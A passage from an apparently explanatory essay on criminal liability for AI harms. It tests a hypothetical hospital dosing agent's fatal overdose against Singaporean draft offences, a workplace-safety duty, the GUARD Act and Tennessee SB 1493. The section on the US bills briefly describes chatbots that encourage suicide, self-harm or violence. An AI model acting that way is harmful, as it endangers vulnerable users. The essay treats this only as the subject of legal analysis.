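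Krook proposes several offences. Users and people hired by AI agents would be strictly liable for risks that are common knowledge, and anyone who knowingly bypassed an AI's safeguards would commit an offence of intent. Developers would be strictly liable for public harm and systemic risks.

The hospital is the user. If it is common knowledge that AI agents sometimes get doses wrong, the prosecutor would only have to prove that the agent's overdose killed the patient. The vendor's liability depends on whether one death counts as a "public harm". Two overdoses a day across 50 hospitals probably would. The nurse who connected the drip resembles a person hired for an errand, and under existing law would normally be innocent if they did not know that the dose was dangerous. A broad strict liability offence could remove that protection, so legislators would need to limit it.

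### Singapore's alternatives

In 2018 Singapore's Penal Code Review Committee drafted two offences for computer programs in general, each punishable by up to a year in prison, a fine of up to S$5,000, or both. The Singapore Academy of Law's *Report on Criminal Liability, Robotics and AI Systems* (2021) reprints them.

One offence covers anyone who makes, alters or uses a program so rashly or negligently that it endangers life or is likely to injure someone. Nobody has to be hurt, so the vendor could have been guilty on the day it released the agent. The other offence applies if a program is likely to cause injury, danger or "annoyance to the public" and the person in charge of it knowingly fails to take reasonable steps to prevent this. A hospital that learned of one overdose and left the agent running might commit this offence. "Likely" would be hard to apply, because an overdose is unlikely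 on any one change but very likely within a month. Including "annoyance" could extend the offence to a great deal of ordinary software.

The committee thought it premature to legislate, partly because no other country had such rules and AI companies might avoid the first country to adopt them. The Singapore Academy of Law thought the drafts helped to identify who was responsible, but left developers unsure what they had to do. It suggested limiting any such offence to high-risk uses or defining the duties more precisely.

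Its report also considers harms that nobody caused through negligence. In 2017 a Singapore train in automatic mode hit a stationary train and injured 38 people. Investigators found no human error. A protective feature on the stationary train had been disabled unexpectedly, so the moving train's system registered it as having three cars instead of six. For cases like this, the report suggests borrowing from workplace safety law, under which employers must take every reasonably practicable measure to avoid harm.

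For AI, the duty would fall on the company best placed to prevent the harm. That might be the company that can diagnose and repair the system, designs how people interact with it, or can change it remotely. In the hospital case, the vendor does all three, but the hospital decided to leave the agent unsupervised and could also have a duty.

The prosecutor would first have to show an apparent breach, perhaps by proving that the agent had no dose limit, but would not need to prove exactly how the missing limit led to the death. The vendor would then have to show that it had done everything reasonably practicable. It would be acquitted if the overdose came from a fault that no practicable measure could have prevented.

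This duty seems to fit the hospital case best, because liability under it depends on what the vendor and hospital could have done, not on what anyone was thinking. But it puts a heavy burden on defendants, and the Singapore Academy of Law would reserve it for exceptional situations with acute risks and strong public demand for accountability. The Academy presents the duty as an option, not a recommendation, and notes that legislators could enforce the same duty with civil penalties or by suspending licences. Singapore is not known to have adopted this duty for AI or either of the draft offences.

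### Bills in Congress and Tennessee

American bills have focused on chatbots. Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced the GUARD Act in October 2025. The bill would make it a federal crime to design or offer a chatbot knowing that it encourages suicide, self-harm or imminent violence, or with reckless disregard for whether it does. The maximum fine would be $100,000 per offence. Congress is not known to have passed the bill.

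A Tennessee bill introduced that December, SB 1493, would make it a crime to knowingly train an AI to encourage suicide or criminal homicide, to provide emotional support, or to act as a companion. The offence would be a class A felony, the same grade as second-degree murder in Tennessee. The state is not known to have enacted the bill.

Neither bill creates a homicide offence, because neither requires anyone to die. A prosecutor would therefore not have to prove that a chatbot caused a suicide, one of the main obstacles in Florida's investigation of OpenAI. Prosecutors would still have to prove the required mental state. The Tennessee bill's ban on deliberately training a chatbot to encourage killing would apply to almost nobody, because few developers do that, but its ban on emotional support could apply to many companies that meant no harm. The GUARD Act's recklessness standard is more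 realistic, since it would cover a company that knew its chatbot encouraged suicide and kept offering it.

Neither would apply to the hospital's agent, because it did not encourage anyone to do anything. Abbott and Sarch suggest a broader "AI Abuse Act" that could also punish people who fail to design, test or monitor their systems responsibly. That Act might well cover the vendor's decision to release the agent.

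### Punishment without blame

The usual objection to strict criminal liability is that it convicts people who did nothing wrong. Abbott and Sarch have "serious reservations" about it and would accept it only as a last resort, for unusually dangerous activities. They doubt that using AI qualifies, since in some fields it may soon be unreasonable not to use it. If the hospital's agent makes fewer mistakes than its doctors, a strict liability offence would punish the hospital even though it chose the safer option.

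One reply is to limit the penalty to fines on companies, which can prepare for the cost and choose whether to enter the business. This reduces the injustice but also removes much of the reason for using criminal law, because civil strict liability can already make a company pay. A conviction adds public condemnation, which means less if courts must condemn careful and careless companies alike. The workplace model answers the objection better because a company that took every practicable precaution has a defence, if it can prove it did.

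### Junior staff as scapegoats

The test engineer named on the report of the two overdoses and the nurse named on the patient's chart are easier to identify than the executive who set the release date or the hospital manager who cut the night staff. Any offence that requires an individual defendant could therefore repeat the outcome in Tempe, where only the safety driver was convicted.

Abbott and Sarch foresee that a company might appoint a low-level employee as its Responsible Person to serve as a "fall guy". They would require an executive instead, as American securities regulators do for certain company filings. An executive, unlike the engineer, has the authority to delay a release. But an executive may not have heard about the overdoses, and convicting one for a subordinate's silence would again punish someone who bears little blame. Legislators could avoid this by defining the duty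 as something the executive can personally do, such as making sure no product ships until someone has investigated every unexplained overdose.

Prosecuting only the company protects junior staff from prison, but it also protects the product manager who read the results and approved the release. If the evidence shows that the manager knew of the danger and had a cheap way to avoid it, other employees' innocence is little reason to spare the manager.

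### Companies that avoid learning of risks

The vendor's two test results are the best evidence against it. If it had run only 1,000 tests, with the same underlying error rate, it would have had about an 82 percent chance of seeing no overdoses. A law that punishes only known risks therefore gives companies a reason to test less. Treating software records as corporate knowledge could similarly give them a reason to keep fewer records.

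Criminal law already treats some deliberate ignorance as knowledge. Under the Model Penal Code, a person who is aware of a high probability that a fact exists normally counts as knowing it. But a vendor that suspects an error rate of one in 5,000 is not aware of a high probability that any particular dose is wrong. Britain's offences for withholding safety information about self-driving cars would help only if regulators had required the missing tests.

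Negligence is a better answer, because it depends on what the company should have known. A prosecutor could argue that 1,000 tests were far too few for software that would soon make 10,000 dose changes a day. The workplace model makes this easier, because the vendor would have to prove that its testing was adequate. A regulator could also set a minimum number of tests. With 50,000 runs, the chance of missing the problem would fall to about one in 22,000.
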